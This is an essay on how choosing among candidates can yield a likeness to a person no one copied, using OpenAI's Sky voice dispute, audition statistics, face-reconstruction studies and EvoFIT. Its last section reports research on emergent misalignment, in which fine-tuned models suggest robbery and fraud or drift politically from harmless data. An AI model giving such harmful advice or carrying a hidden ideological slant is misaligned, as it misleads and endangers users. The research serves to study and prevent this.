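# When selection produces a forbidden likeness: intent, detection and audit

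## The rule against deliberate mimicry and the case of ChatGPT's Sky voice

In May 2024 OpenAI defended Sky, one of the spoken voices of its chatbot ChatGPT, against the complaint that it sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson. Its post, *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), says that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice". A similar rule could protect a face or a way of writing. Such rules forbid copying, but developers of AI systems get much of what they want by gathering many candidates, scoring them and keeping the ones they like. A system made this way can end up resembling a particular person even though nobody copied anything from that person at any step. It is then hard to say what would count as breaking the rule, and even harder to establish whether the developer did so.

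OpenAI's sentence rules out only deliberate mimicry, so a company that hires an impersonator breaks the rule, but one that arrives at the same sound by luck does not, however upset the celebrity may be. The post defines neither "deliberately" nor "distinctive", and it gives no procedure for checking a voice before release. Two months earlier, OpenAI had recommended a stricter standard. *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a company post of 29 March 2024 which recommended that any broad deployment of synthetic voices should come with a "no-go voice list" to block voices "too similar to prominent figures". A check against such a list depends only on the sound, so Sky could have failed it even if everyone involved had acted in good faith and complied with the May rule.

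### How OpenAI chose the voice

OpenAI says it began work on ChatGPT's voices in early 2023, when it drew up criteria with independent casting directors and producers. They wanted actors who came from diverse backgrounds or spoke several languages, and a voice that felt timeless, inspired trust and was easy to listen to. One criterion was a "warm, engaging, confidence-inspiring, charismatic voice with rich tone". The casting agency issued its call on 10 May 2023. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024), the flier sought nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 years old, and it repeated the words about warmth and charisma.

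More than 400 actors sent in recordings in under a week, each reading from a script of ChatGPT responses on subjects such as mindfulness, travel plans and the user's day. In May the casting team picked 14 of them, shortened that list further and presented its favourites to OpenAI, where an internal team chose five voices: Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. The five actors flew to San Francisco in June and July to record. OpenAI then made the synthetic voices with a text-to-speech model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) explains that the model can generate speech from text and a few seconds of sample audio. Sky is therefore an acknowledged copy of the voice of an actress whom OpenAI hired and paid. The company has withheld her name to protect her privacy.

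On 11 September 2023, after the recordings were finished, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman spoke with Johansson about voicing ChatGPT. Johansson had voiced Samantha, the AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. She declined through her agent a week later. OpenAI released the five voices on 25 September, and a reporter in the Anchorage Daily News (2023) noted that same day that Sky "sounds somewhat similar to Scarlett Johansson". Peter Deng, OpenAI's vice president of consumer products, told the reporter that the company had not meant any of the voices to sound like a specific person. OpenAI therefore knew from the first day that a listener had heard the resemblance, and it kept Sky in the product for almost eight months.

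On 10 May 2024 Altman contacted Johansson's team again and asked whether she would reconsider. Three days later OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model built for more natural spoken conversation, and used Sky's voice in the demonstration. Altman posted the single word "her" on X. The new assistant was also livelier than the old one. In one of the company's videos, it answered a compliment with "oh stop it, you're making me blush" (Grantham-Philips, 2024, *Scarlett Johansson says she’s ‘shocked, angered and in disbelief’ over Sam Altman*). Viewers immediately compared it with the film. Johansson's lawyers wrote two letters asking OpenAI to explain exactly how it had made the voice, and on 19 May the company paused Sky. In October 2026, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* still listed the other four voices from 2023, but not Sky.

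### What each side says the facts show

Johansson published her statement on 20 May 2024, and Quartz printed it in full. She wrote that Altman had told her that her voice "would be comforting to people". When she heard the demonstration, she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" that he would pursue a voice so like hers that her closest friends could not tell the difference. She read his one-word post as a hint that the similarity was intentional. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*, a column written before the casting records came out, drew the same conclusion, arguing that Altman wanted a real-life *Her* and that OpenAI went ahead with the closest voice it could get after Johansson refused. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer who spoke to The Washington Post, was more careful. He thought OpenAI's second approach to Johansson, just before the launch, would need explaining.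 A company that has hired someone else and does not want a resemblance has no obvious reason to go back to her.

Altman replied that Sky's voice was not Johansson's, that it "was never intended to resemble hers", and that OpenAI had cast Sky's actress before anyone approached Johansson. Johansson said Altman had wanted to hire her to voice the system, but according to OpenAI's timeline he wanted her as a sixth voice alongside the five already recorded.

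The Washington Post then looked into the casting, using documents that OpenAI supplied, recordings, and interviews with casting directors and the actress's agent. It reported that OpenAI hired the actress in June 2023, months before Altman spoke to Johansson. The agent said the actress had confirmed that OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or the film to her. The reporters listened to brief recordings of her first voice test and found her natural voice identical to Sky. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, told the newspaper that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, alone decided on the voices, and that Altman was travelling for much of the casting and was not closely involved. In a statement passed on by her agent, the actress wrote that people who know her closely had never compared her to Johansson.

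If those dates are right, Sky's actress was already under contract when Johansson said no, and the popular account in which OpenAI went looking for a substitute after her refusal is wrong. TechRadar's *When I heard the released demo, I was shocked*, an opinion piece from August 2026, still describes Altman as pushing on with a near-identical voice after she refused. That account follows the pattern of Midler v. Ford, the 1980s case in which Ford hired an impersonator after the singer Bette Midler refused to appear in its advertisements.

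The dates have much less bearing on whether anyone involved had the film in mind in the spring of 2023. The people choosing among the tapes may have said or thought things that OpenAI did not tell the actress. Michigan Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) listed as unknown whether Altman ever privately told the casting team that Johansson should be an inspiration. The evidence on Johansson's side is also limited, since nearly all of it comes from after the casting. The two approaches to Johansson and the "her" post would fit a plan that existed from the start, but they would fit equally well with an executive who loved the film, noticed late that one of the finished voices recalled it, and enjoyed the association.

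A third reaction came from developers who thought withdrawing the voice was the mistake. Jones (2024), in *Developers criticize OpenAI for disabling the AI voice for ChatGPT*, quotes Ben Parry, an AI researcher outside OpenAI, who objected to removing a voice "simply because it remotely resembles another person". Parry feared that others would demand the removal of voices on equally subjective grounds.

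### Selection, target and access

A *selection process* is any procedure that produces or scores candidates and keeps some of them. Casting is a familiar example, and two others are very important in AI. *Fine-tuning* is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which someone has selected. *Preference optimisation* trains a model towards the outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, score more highly. This selection is spread over thousands of small judgments, and there may be no one who knows what they favour overall.

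The *target* is the person or style that a rule forbids a system to imitate. In the Sky case the target is Johansson, but that could mean her ordinary speaking voice or her performance as Samantha. Many of the comparisons in May 2024 were with the film. A rule about "a celebrity's distinctive voice" does not specify which of the two it protects.

*Access* means exposure to the target, which can happen in two ways. The first is through data. A key question for Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut down "Her" voice* (2024) was whether OpenAI had ever used recordings of Johansson to train or shape Sky. Even thezvi, who was sure OpenAI was lying about the coincidence, assumed it had not. OpenAI's two posts attribute the voices to hired actors but do not list the recordings the company used to train the underlying text-to-speech model.

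The other way is through the people who choose and score, and here exposure is much harder to rule out. Altman had called *Her* his favourite film about AI and, as Michigan Public reported, praised it as "prophetic". Any casting director in 2023 could have seen it. But when NPR asked Murati about the resemblance, she said, "I actually had to go and listen to Scarlett Johansson's voice", as quoted in Central Florida Public Media's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024). By Jang's account Murati made the decision, so her statement amounts to a denial of access. If true, it strongly supports OpenAI's case, though a person can absorb the sound of a film without being able to name the voice.

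Access alone proves little, because millions of people have heard Johansson speak and most of them would choose a ChatGPT voice without thinking of her.

### Three kinds of likeness

If Sky does resemble Johansson closely enough for the question to matter, we can ask whether the resemblance would have arisen if Johansson had never existed, and whether anyone aimed for it. The answers give three kinds of likeness, and the public evidence doesn't rule out any of them in Sky's case.

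An *independent likeness* would have arisen even if the target had never existed. In this version, the casting team wanted a warm and charismatic voice because people like listening to them, and would have wanted one even if Johansson and *Her* had never existed. One of the 400 actors naturally had such a voice. So do Johansson and a fair number of other actresses. In a laboratory comparison with about 600 actresses, Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored as closer to Sky than Johansson did. The likeness is real but has nothing to do with her, just as someone with a common accent sounds like many strangers.

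A *dependent likeness* arises because the target shaped the data, the tastes or the scores, though nobody aimed at it. For example, a panel listening to the 14 shortlisted tapes might include people who saw *Her* years ago. The film was for many people the first convincing portrait of a machine they might want to talk to, and it could have left these panelists with an unexamined sense that a friendly AI sounds intimate and a little husky. They would prefer the tape that matched and accurately describe it as "warm" and "engaging", without mentioning the film, because they weren't thinking of it. If an actress with a bright, clipped delivery had played Samantha, they would have preferred a different tape. In this scenario, every document that The Washington Post examined could read as it does, the agent's account could be accurate, and everyone at OpenAI who denied imitating Johansson could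 be sincere, even though ChatGPT would have sounded different without her.

The film could have influenced the result before the panel chose a voice. It could have shaped the criteria, so that "warm" and "rich tone" were on the list before anyone auditioned. It could also have influenced the actors, some of whom may have started to sound like the most famous chatbot in cinema when given a script of chatbot lines. The actress's statement that Sky is just her natural voice is evidence against this last possibility in her case, but not against the film's influence on the criteria or the panel.

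*Deliberate mimicry* is a resemblance that someone, or the system itself, aimed at. In this version, a person with influence over the casting wanted ChatGPT to sound like Samantha and steered the choice accordingly. One remark in a meeting would have been enough, or one listener's private decision to hold out for the tape that sounded most like the film. Nobody would have had to tell the actress, alter her recordings or put Johansson's name in an email. Altman, Murati and Deng have publicly denied this version in particular.

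thezvi broke the accusation into four separate questions that cut across this scheme in a useful way: did OpenAI cast the actress because she sounded like Johansson, did the actress try to mimic Johansson, did OpenAI adjust the voice afterwards to bring it closer, and did it train on Johansson's recordings? A yes to any of the first three would mean deliberate mimicry. A yes to the fourth would prove access, but not yet an aim, since a developer can sweep up a famous voice in a large collection of audio without knowing that it is there. And if the answer to all four is no, the likeness may still be dependent. The panel with the unexamined taste for *Her* would pass the whole questionnaire.

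Someone on the panel might have wanted a Johansson soundalike, while the others would have picked the same actress anyway for unrelated reasons. It seems best to count the likeness as deliberate, because a rule containing the word "deliberately" is about what people were trying to do. But then proving that someone aimed at a likeness doesn't prove that this affected the choice.

### Who could have intended it

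Calling a likeness deliberate means saying that someone or something intended it, and a process with this many stages has four candidates.

The people who wrote the brief could have targeted a particular voice by naming it or by describing it so narrowly that only that voice fit. OpenAI's published criteria do neither. They covered all five voices, and Cove and Juniper also met them, so the criteria cannot have singled out Johansson. If the brief contributed to the likeness, it did so by leaving the people choosing the voices room to follow their taste.

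Intent is more likely to be found among the people who chose the voice. The outside casting team reduced 400 voices to 14 and then to fewer. An internal team at OpenAI reviewed what was left, and Murati, by Jang's account, had the final say. Someone seeking a likeness at any one of these stages could have decided the result, provided that a suitable voice had survived the earlier stages. A later choice gets less attention than the casting. In May 2024 OpenAI had five voices and presented its new model with the one that a journalist had compared to Johansson the previous September. Somebody may have wanted the resemblance at that point even if nobody had wanted it in 2023. OpenAI's sentence leaves open whether featuring an existing voice for its likeness counts as mimicking a celebrity. Altman plainly wanted Johansson's voice, since he asked for it twice, but by the company's account he was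 not one of the people choosing.

The third candidate is the optimising procedure, the training that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its output scores well. Training a text-to-speech model rewards output that matches recorded speech. One could say the procedure aims at that match, but only in the thin sense that a thermostat aims at a temperature. Sky's training rewarded a match with the hired actress's voice, so if she happened to sound like Johansson, the procedure would have reproduced that resemblance along with the rest of her voice. Preference optimisation is less simple because its score is human approval, and people may approve of a voice because it reminds them of the target.

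The last possible source of intent is the trained model. A system that only turns text into speech in a given voice has little scope for aims of its own. GPT-4o had more, because it varied its tone to suit the conversation, and much of what reminded viewers of *Her* was its teasing and quick warmth, which a voice sample alone does not supply. Murati told NPR, in an interview that Central Florida Public Media carried, that the flirtatious banter was "not preset" and depended on what the user gave the model. But OpenAI had worked on the assistant's manner with a film director, and one line they wrote departs from the film. If a user asked it to be a girlfriend, ChatGPT was to reply "consider me a cheerleader, not a participant". A model that has absorbed a great deal of writing about *Her* could conceivably slide towards Samantha's manner, without being told to, when people address it as a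 friendly talking machine. None of the reporting on Sky tested that idea, and there is much less evidence that models take on the manner of a particular named person unprompted than that they take on general styles and personas.

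## How choosing among candidates can produce a likeness

An impersonator puts information about the target directly into a performance by copying a recording. Choosing among candidates also puts information into a product, but more slowly. A panel that chooses one voice from 400 changes none of them, but the chosen voice reflects the panel's taste. If the panel favours voices like the target's, for any reason, the chosen voice will tend to resemble the target's. How close the resemblance is depends mostly on how closely the panel's taste tracks similarity to the target, and on whether the panel chooses once or repeatedly.

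### How much one choice can do

Choosing one candidate among n conveys at most log2 n bits of information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. For the 400 auditions in the Sky case, that is about 8.6 bits. Finding a likeness takes much less information than singling out one person among eight billion, which takes about 33 bits. If one actress in 400 would remind listeners of the target, 8.6 bits is enough to find her.

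Picking one candidate from n can also make an outcome at most n times as probable as it would be for a single random candidate, because at least one of the n candidates must have it. Suppose that one actress in a million sounds so much like the target that close friends would confuse the two. A panel that auditions 400 randomly chosen actresses then has at most a 1 in 2,500 chance of ending up with such a voice, even if it is looking for one.

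Developers of language models use the same procedure under the name *best-of-n sampling*. The model produces n answers to a prompt, a scoring program ranks them, and the developer keeps the top one. Researchers measure how far this shifts the output with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. They take the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made each output, then average it over the selected outputs.

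The derivation is short if no two candidates tie. Rank the candidates by quality and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A random candidate is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The winner falls below u only if all n candidates do, which happens with probability u^n, so selection multiplies the probability of a candidate at percentile u by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over all winners gives

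divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 400 this is 4.99 in natural units, or 7.2 bits.

Many papers had treated this formula as exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which the scorer prefers. However many answers the developer draws, the preferred answer's probability can rise only from one half to one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so rare that the same one almost never appears twice among the n. It therefore describes an audition well, because voices vary continuously and no two are quite alike. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives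 the same bound from the statistics of ranked samples and adds bounds for other measures of divergence.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that the winner beats a fresh random candidate at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 99.75% for 400 candidates. A developer can therefore get close to a perfect win rate in head-to-head comparisons while moving the output by a limited amount. Any movement towards the target likeness has to fit inside those 7.2 bits, along with everything else the panel cares about.

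### A hypothetical audition with 400 candidates

Suppose each of 400 candidates has a quality score, which the panel uses to choose, and a resemblance score, which nobody calculates. Both scores follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the correlation between them is 0.5. That correlation is invented, and the reporting on Sky contains no measured value.

The best of 400 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.97 standard deviations above the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.38, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. With a correlation of 0.5, a candidate's expected resemblance is half of their quality, so the winner lies on average about 1.48 standard deviations towards the target. Winners vary around that average because their quality varies a little and because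 three quarters of the variance in resemblance is unrelated to quality. Together these give a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.38² + 0.75), or about 0.89. A resemblance of 2 is therefore (2 − 1.48)/0.89 = 0.58 standard deviations above the winners' average, and about 28% of winners exceed it, compared with about 2.3% of random candidates.

The panel has made a marked resemblance to the target twelve times as likely without comparing anyone to her, and it could have done so even if none of its members had heard of her.

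The chance that the winner lies more than two standard deviations towards the target depends on the correlation and the number of candidates, as follows.

| Correlation between quality and resemblance | Best of 100 | Best of 400 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 28% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 71% | 95% |

The correlation matters far more than the size of the pool. With a correlation of 0.5, going from 400 candidates to 10,000 raises the chance from 28% to 47%. Keeping 400 candidates but increasing the correlation to 0.8 raises it from 28% to 71%. With no correlation, a bigger pool makes no difference. If the correlation is negative, choosing on quality moves the winner away from the target.

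Two standard deviations is not an especially striking likeness, since about nine of the original 400 candidates would be that close. At three standard deviations, the chance rises from 0.13% for a random candidate to about 4.4% for the winner, which is a larger proportional increase but would still make the result a surprise. Keeping several voices gives a company more chances of including a likeness. If the panel takes the top five, as OpenAI did with its own shortlist, the chance that at least one of them lies more than two standard deviations towards the target is roughly two in three, compared with 11% for five random candidates.

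Measured by the divergence, the winner's resemblance has shifted by only about 1.6 bits out of the 7.2. The rest of the panel's choice reflected aspects of quality unrelated to the target. So selection can produce a noticeable likeness even when it is a fairly inefficient way to make a copy.

The calculation gives the same result whatever the source of the correlation, so it is impossible to tell an independent likeness from a dependent one by the scores alone. That requires looking at where the panel's taste came from.

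### Why repeated rounds go further

A single round of selection can only return a candidate already in the pool. If the choosers can make new candidates from the winner and choose again, the whole pool changes, and types that were extremely rare at the start become common.

Animal breeders have a formula for this, the *breeder's equation*:

R = h²S.

The selection differential, S, is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. The heritability, h², is the share of that advantage that their offspring inherit on average. The response, R, is the rise in the average from one generation to the next. If the parents stand 2 units above the average and the heritability is 0.5, the next generation starts 1 unit higher, and the breeder can select again from there. A trait the breeder ignores will also change if inherited differences in it are correlated with inherited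 differences in the trait the breeder wants.

Suppose a developer in the hypothetical audition uses synthetic voices and considers the same total of 400 candidates, but in five rounds of 80. After each of the first four rounds, the developer makes 80 new voices with the original spread, centred halfway between the old average and the winner. This amounts to a heritability of 0.5. The best of 80 is about 2.42 standard deviations above the average, so each of these rounds raises average quality by 1.21 standard deviations, and the final choice adds the full 2.42. The last winner ends up about 7.3 standard deviations above the original average on quality and 3.6 towards the target. The chance that it lies more than two standard deviations towards the target is about 90%, compared with 28% for a single round of 400.

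This depends on two generous assumptions. One is that every round supplies new variation as wide as the first, but breeders find that progress stalls once a population has used up its inherited differences. The other is that the correlation holds far outside the range where it was first observed. A voice seven standard deviations "warmer" than average might not sound human, let alone like the target.

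A process with several stages doesn't always count as repeated rounds. OpenAI narrowed its pool of actors in stages, but everyone who remained had been there at the start, so each chosen voice still carries at most 8.6 bits. With trained models, the winners of one round can shape the candidates of the next, because a developer can train on the winners and then sample again. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta used best-of-n outputs to fine-tune its language model Llama 2.

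Repetition also lets the choosers supply more information. A panel that picks one of 400 candidates shown together supplies at most 8.6 bits. If the same candidates are shown as 200 pairs, the panel supplies up to one bit per pair, or 200 bits in all, provided that a later step combines the answers. Psychologists have based an experimental method on this fact.

### How a face emerges from random noise

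The method, called *reverse correlation*, grew out of research on hearing and on detecting faint signals. Participants in such studies sometimes report a signal when there is only noise, and they tend to do so when the noise happens to match what they expect. If a researcher averages enough of the noise patterns that a participant mistook for a signal, the random variation cancels out and the expected pattern remains.

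*Visualising mental representations* (2017), a guide to the method, describes an extreme case. Gosselin and Schyns asked participants whether they could see the letter S in squares of 50 by 50 random pixels, none of which contained a letter. After 20,000 trials, the average of the squares in which participants had reported an S showed the letter.

A face is much more complicated than a letter, so researchers usually lay the noise over the same blurred photograph of an average face each time. In the most common version, a participant sees the face twice, once with a random pattern over it and once with the inverse of that pattern, and picks the one that better fits some description. A typical study uses 300 to 1,000 choices. The researcher then averages the chosen patterns and lays the result over the original face.

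Mangini and Biederman applied this to named people in 2004. *There Are 52 Significant Differences Between Tom Cruise and John Travolta*, a 2004 post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, reprints their abstract. Observers sorted noisy faces as male or female in one task, as happy or unhappy in another, and as Tom Cruise or John Travolta in a third. The underlying face was midway between the two categories and stayed the same throughout each task, though the observers did not know this. Only the noise made a picture look more like one actor or the other. The researchers subtracted the average noise of one category from that of the other and combined the result with the face. They report that the images appeared to be excellent prototypes of their categories. The likeness to Cruise came from the observers' answers, since nobody had drawn him or adjusted a feature to match him.

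Dotsch and Todorov (2012), in *Reverse Correlating Social Face Perception*, did the same with traits. Participants repeatedly chose which of two noisy versions of one face looked more trustworthy, and others did so for untrustworthy, dominant or submissive. A separate group then judged the averaged images and saw the intended traits in them. Most of the information was around the mouth, eyes, eyebrows and hair. According to *Visualising mental representations*, the trustworthy face had a faint smile and slightly feminine features, and the untrustworthy one looked faintly angry and more masculine, although participants had been asked only about trust. Something similar happens when a casting brief specifies a voice that "inspires trust", because the choosers fill in the concrete features from their own idea of what trustworthy people look or sound like.

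This method can mislead researchers because it produces an image even when the participant clicks at random. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, devised a test that compares the strength of the averaged pattern with what random choices would produce. They tried it on simulated participants who made 1,000 choices each. When all the choices were random, the test wrongly found a signal in 4.8% of the runs. When the participant followed a rule in only 375 choices and guessed in the other 625, it found the signal in 97.5%. The rule was to pick the brighter picture, which is much cruder than a preference for someone's face, but the result shows that a large set of choices can reveal a preference even when most of them are guesses.

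Named individuals are harder to recover than traits. *Visualising mental representations* reports that noise-based studies have had little success with them unless the underlying face already resembles the person. The underlying face in Mangini and Biederman's study did, because it was midway between Cruise and Travolta, so observers only had to shift it toward one or the other. The same limit applied to the 400 auditions, where a panel could find a close likeness only if the pool contained one.

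Better candidates remove much of the difficulty. Zhan (2019), in a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, replaced the noise with computer-generated three-dimensional faces and asked people to find a familiar colleague. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* gives the example of a colleague called Mary, a white Western woman of 36. The program starts from the average face of women of that description and adds random individual features, so every candidate could pass for a relative of Mary but none is a copy of her. The participant sees six faces at a time, picks the one most like Mary and rates how similar it is. According to *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, there were 1,800 such choices for each colleague, among 10,800 faces. Those choices could provide at most about 4,650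 bits of information. They revealed which facial features people had stored in memory, and the reconstructions succeeded.

The later study also ran the task with neural networks trained to predict people's similarity ratings, selecting the face with the highest predicted rating from each set of six. A model of human judgment can thus replace a person, who might tire over 1,800 rounds. The candidates have also improved. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* uses photorealistic generated faces where older studies used noise.

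### How witnesses evolve a suspect's face

Police use a program called EvoFIT, in which a witness to a crime produces a picture of the offender by choosing among faces. Older systems ask the witness to describe the nose, eyes and mouth separately. People do this badly, but they are much better at recognising a whole face.

*EvoFIT* (Frowd, Hancock and Carson, 2004) describes a program that produces a likeness of an offender from a witness's choices. Its statistical model, built from photographs of 72 young white men, defines a face by 71 numbers, some for shape and others for shading. The program fills in these numbers at random to make 18 faces. The witness selects about six that look most like the offender and marks the best one. The program then mixes the numbers of the chosen faces to make a new set, giving the best face twice as many chances to be a parent. It also replaces about one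 number in ten with a random value to maintain variety, and carries the best face over unchanged. The witness repeats this until the likeness is acceptable. There are 18,564 ways to pick six faces from 18, so each selection can carry about 14 bits of information, more than an entire 400-person audition.

To tune the program, its developers replaced the witness with a procedure that always picked the faces with the smallest pixel-by-pixel difference from a target, and ran it for 70 targets. The number of faces per screen made little difference between 10 and 32. Fewer faces over more generations did as well as more faces over fewer generations.

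Real witnesses did much worse than the theory might suggest. In the first comparison, people correctly named 10% of the EvoFIT pictures and 17% of those from E-FIT, an existing system. EvoFIT did poorly because of the targets' age, as it had been trained only on young men. In a second study, where the targets were of a suitable age and stayed visible while people made the pictures, EvoFIT did as well as E-FIT.

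*'Co-evolving' a new way to catch criminals* (Frowd, Skelton and colleagues, 2025), written by the system's developers, reports that people who knew the offender recognised the early system's pictures only about 5% of the time. The rate rose to about 25% after the developers blurred the hair and ears, so that witnesses would attend to the inner part of the face, and added controls for overall qualities such as weight and health. It reached 45% when witnesses gave a simpler description beforehand and saw only the inner features until near the end. Most of these changes helped witnesses judge likeness better. In the hypothetical audition, this corresponds to raising the correlation between the chooser's picks and resemblance to the target, which appears from the table to bring the largest gains.

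Police trials showed a similar improvement. In Lancashire, 20% of the pictures led directly to a suspect being identified, and in a later trial in Humberside 60% did. Investigators have now used the system in more than 8,500 cases. The developers have an interest in these figures, and police in real cases also have other clues, but laboratory comparisons support the same conclusion. Frowd, Erickson and colleagues pooled 23 studies in *A Decade of Evolving Composite Techniques* and found that people were more than four times as likely to name a face evolved with EvoFIT as one assembled from separate features.

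### What happens when nobody names the target

Nearly all of these choosers knew what they were looking for. The observers had to decide between Cruise and Travolta, Zhan's participants had a colleague in mind, and a witness is trying to find a particular offender. In the terms of the Sky dispute, they were attempting deliberate mimicry by choice alone, and they often succeeded. This suggests that a developer could imitate an actress without using a recording of her, although the experiments used faces, so the conclusion applies to voices only by analogy. The experiments don't show that a panel asked only for a pleasant voice would drift towards a particular actress. None of them tested this by, for example, showing half of a panel a famous film and then asking everyone to choose a pleasant voice.

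There is some evidence that people's choices reflect things they weren't asked to consider. *Visualising mental representations* describes a Dutch experiment from 2008 in which participants picked the more Moroccan-looking of two noisy faces. The instructions did not mention crime, but the more negatively participants felt about Moroccans, the more criminal and less trustworthy the average of their chosen faces looked to other people. In another study, supporters of the American politician Mitt Romney produced a more trustworthy-looking image of him than other participants did.

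In both studies, a general attitude leaked into the picture. A 2013 study by Imhoff and Dotsch comes closer to the likeness of a particular person. In three separate tasks, German participants chose the faces that looked most like themselves, most German and most European. The averaged image of a European overlapped independently with the image of a German and with the participant's own self-image. Participants had apparently put something of their own face into the image when asked only for a European.

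This is the best evidence here for a dependent likeness to an individual, and it is fairly weak. The same person made all three sets of choices, so their clicking habits could account for part of the overlap. People also know their own face far better than they know any actress's voice. The researchers measured how similar the averaged images were, which does not show whether anyone would have recognised the participant in the European face.

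## How fine-tuning can produce a persona that no training example shows

A developer who fine-tunes a language model chooses the training examples, but the model must also answer questions that none of them covers. If every example is about tax policy, the model's answers about music and immigration often change too, and they tend to change in the same direction. The result is a *persona*, a consistent pattern of behaviour across unrelated tasks, which a developer can miss even after reading every training example.

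### Why the examples point to a common cause

A language model first learns by predicting text that many people wrote. Knowing what kind of person wrote a passage helps predict the rest of it. A writer who wants lower taxes on capital, for example, is more likely than average to oppose rent control. A model that predicts well therefore has to track the type of writer as well as the subject.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes this model on 200 answers about economics, all of which a free-market economist might have written. Training could adjust the model's answers one topic at a time, starting with tariffs, then minimum wages, and so on. It could also make the model more inclined to write as that kind of economist, which would improve all 200 answers at once. This is the simpler change, because the model already contains most of what it needs. But the model has also learned which views on prisons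 or country music such writers tend to hold, so its answers on those subjects change too.

The hint in each example can be weak. Suppose the model initially gives this type of writer a probability of one in a thousand, and each example is only 10% more probable if that type wrote it. Each example then multiplies the odds by 1.1, so the probability rises to about 10% after 50 independent examples and 93% after 100. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but an adjustment that helps with every example accumulates in a similar way, while one that helps with a single example does not.

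OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) recommends asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on", and how that person would behave in other situations. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. The original model had suggested freelance work, but the fine-tuned one suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior beyond the training task *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training a model on insecure code.

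OpenAI also found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced bad answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. When a model had become misaligned after training on insecure code, training it on only 120 examples of secure code returned it to 0% misaligned answers. This quick reversal makes more sense if fine-tuning had mostly strengthened a character the model had already learned.

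Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of an evil persona is overstated. If fine-tuning had simply turned the model into a villain, it should behave badly on every subject. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training examples inside the model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models behaved worse on prompts closer to the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that had only been told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Rewriting the same training content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half. A general character may still be involved, but its influence is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data.

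### Harmless examples that change a model's politics

Wrong medical advice and insecure code are bad data, so a careful developer could remove them. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether harmless-looking examples can have a similar effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers, nearly all of them factually defensible and mild enough to pass moderation.

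The main dataset contains 200 economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base. The answers are right-leaning in one version, left-leaning in another and balanced in a third, all in dry academic prose. A second set has 100 casual questions about musical taste, with answers that suggest either a conservative country fan or a progressive listener who likes pop, indie and hip-hop. Another 150 questions, about musical aesthetics, have answers from either a classical music snob or someone who enjoys everything.

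*Breadth*, one of the two properties measured, is the range of unrelated topics on which the model's position changes. A second model rated each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing), and the shift on a topic was the average score after fine-tuning minus the average before. Across ten topics outside economics, fine-tuning on the right-leaning answers shifted the score by −0.19 on average, and fine-tuning on the left-leaning answers shifted it by +0.17. The shift was statistically significant on all ten, including criminal justice, health and cultural taste. Scores barely changed on questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious.

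The political shift doesn't depend on the judging model, since it also appeared when the researchers offered two options per question and counted which letter each model chose. The model with right-leaning training chose the left-wing option 23% of the time, compared with 60% for the model with balanced training and 84% for the model with left-leaning training. The right-trained models also became more likely to turn right at a fork and to prefer starboard to port. Their choices between east and west, which have no political meaning, didn't change, so the researchers suspect that the effect on directions is shallow.

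*Amplification* is how much further fine-tuning moves the model than *few-shot prompting*, which means showing it a few examples in a prompt. The researchers gave the original model five of the training questions and answers and told it to apply their style and values to every topic. On economics itself, the prompt moved the model by −0.21, most of the −0.26 shift produced by fine-tuning on the right-leaning data. On criminal justice, fine-tuning moved the model by −0.28, while the prompt moved it slightly the other way, by +0.07.

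The gap was much smaller for the left-leaning data. Prompting produced a shift of +0.18 on criminal justice and fine-tuning +0.19, though fine-tuning produced almost twice the shift on history before 1900. The prompt contained only five examples, while fine-tuning went through all 200 four times, so some of the amplification may come simply from more data. A developer can use few-shot prompting as a quick preview of what fine-tuning might do, but it can miss large shifts.

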